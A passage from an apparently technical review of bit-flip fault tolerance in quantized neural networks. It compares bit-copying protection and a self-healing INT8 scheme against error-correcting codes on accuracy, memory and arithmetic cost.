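| Swin-Tiny | 44.50% | 62.46% |

The rates differ between networks, so the rows do not show which network is the most resilient. The results also do not show how much of each gain came from training and how much from the copied bits.

The paper's results show accuracy losses even without faults, although it says the method avoids them. Swin-Tiny's accuracy fell from 85.30% to 78.20% during the two training stages, then to 73.12% after quantization. An ordinary quantized Swin-Tiny scored 72.07%, so a designer who had already accepted that loss would lose no further accuracy by adding the protection. ResNet-18 lost only about one percentage point in total.

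Mohammadi and colleagues don't report how much memory it takes to copy the top bits, but storing two extra copies of one bit in every 8-bit weight would add 25% to the memory the weights need, twice the overhead of the usual 64-bit error-correcting code. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that training against altered images made ResNet-18 less tolerant of bit flips, much as Dangarikar and Merkel found with zeroed weights. Fault-aware training recovered part of the loss.

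### Repairing weights while the network runs

Ma and Bloom's self-healing INT8 network uses extra arithmetic instead of extra memory. They train each row of weights to follow a pattern made from up to 32 cosine waves. When the network runs, software looks for values that depart sharply from the pattern and recalculates them from the other values in the row. It repairs the sums in each layer in the same way.

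The six test tasks each involved predicting a number, such as a house price or the remaining life of an engine. The networks had only 18,000 to 70,000 parameters. All the faults were simulated bit flips in stored weights and biases. There were no faults in the scales or activations, and no radiation-beam test. The extra arithmetic needed for protection was calculated rather than measured on a device.

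Self-healing roughly doubled the number of bit flips a network could accumulate before its prediction error rose by 5%, while the usual error-correcting code multiplied it by 1.62. At a 50% rise in error, self-healing still doubled the limit, but the code barely helped because too many memory words contained several wrong bits. When no more than 1% of bits were wrong, however, the code generally removed more of the error than self-healing did. It also did better at the 5% limit if only a tenth of particle strikes flipped several bits, instead of the third that Ma and Bloom assumed.

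By one calculation, self-healing needs 2 to 2.5 times as many multiply-accumulate operations, a heavy load for most devices, while the usual error-correcting code adds 12.5% to memory and almost no arithmetic. If energy use is proportional to the number of operations, pruning would have to remove 50–60% of the network's operations just to offset the extra energy. Training for self-healing also raised the fault-free error, by a median of 0.3% and by 11.8% in the worst case.

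Ma and Bloom estimate that in low Earth orbit, the error of their most fault-sensitive network would rise by 5% in 1.7 years without protection and in six years with self-healing. But the training had already raised this network's error by 11.8%. An operator who can reload the weights from a protected copy every month would prevent most of the build-up of faults without the extra arithmetic.
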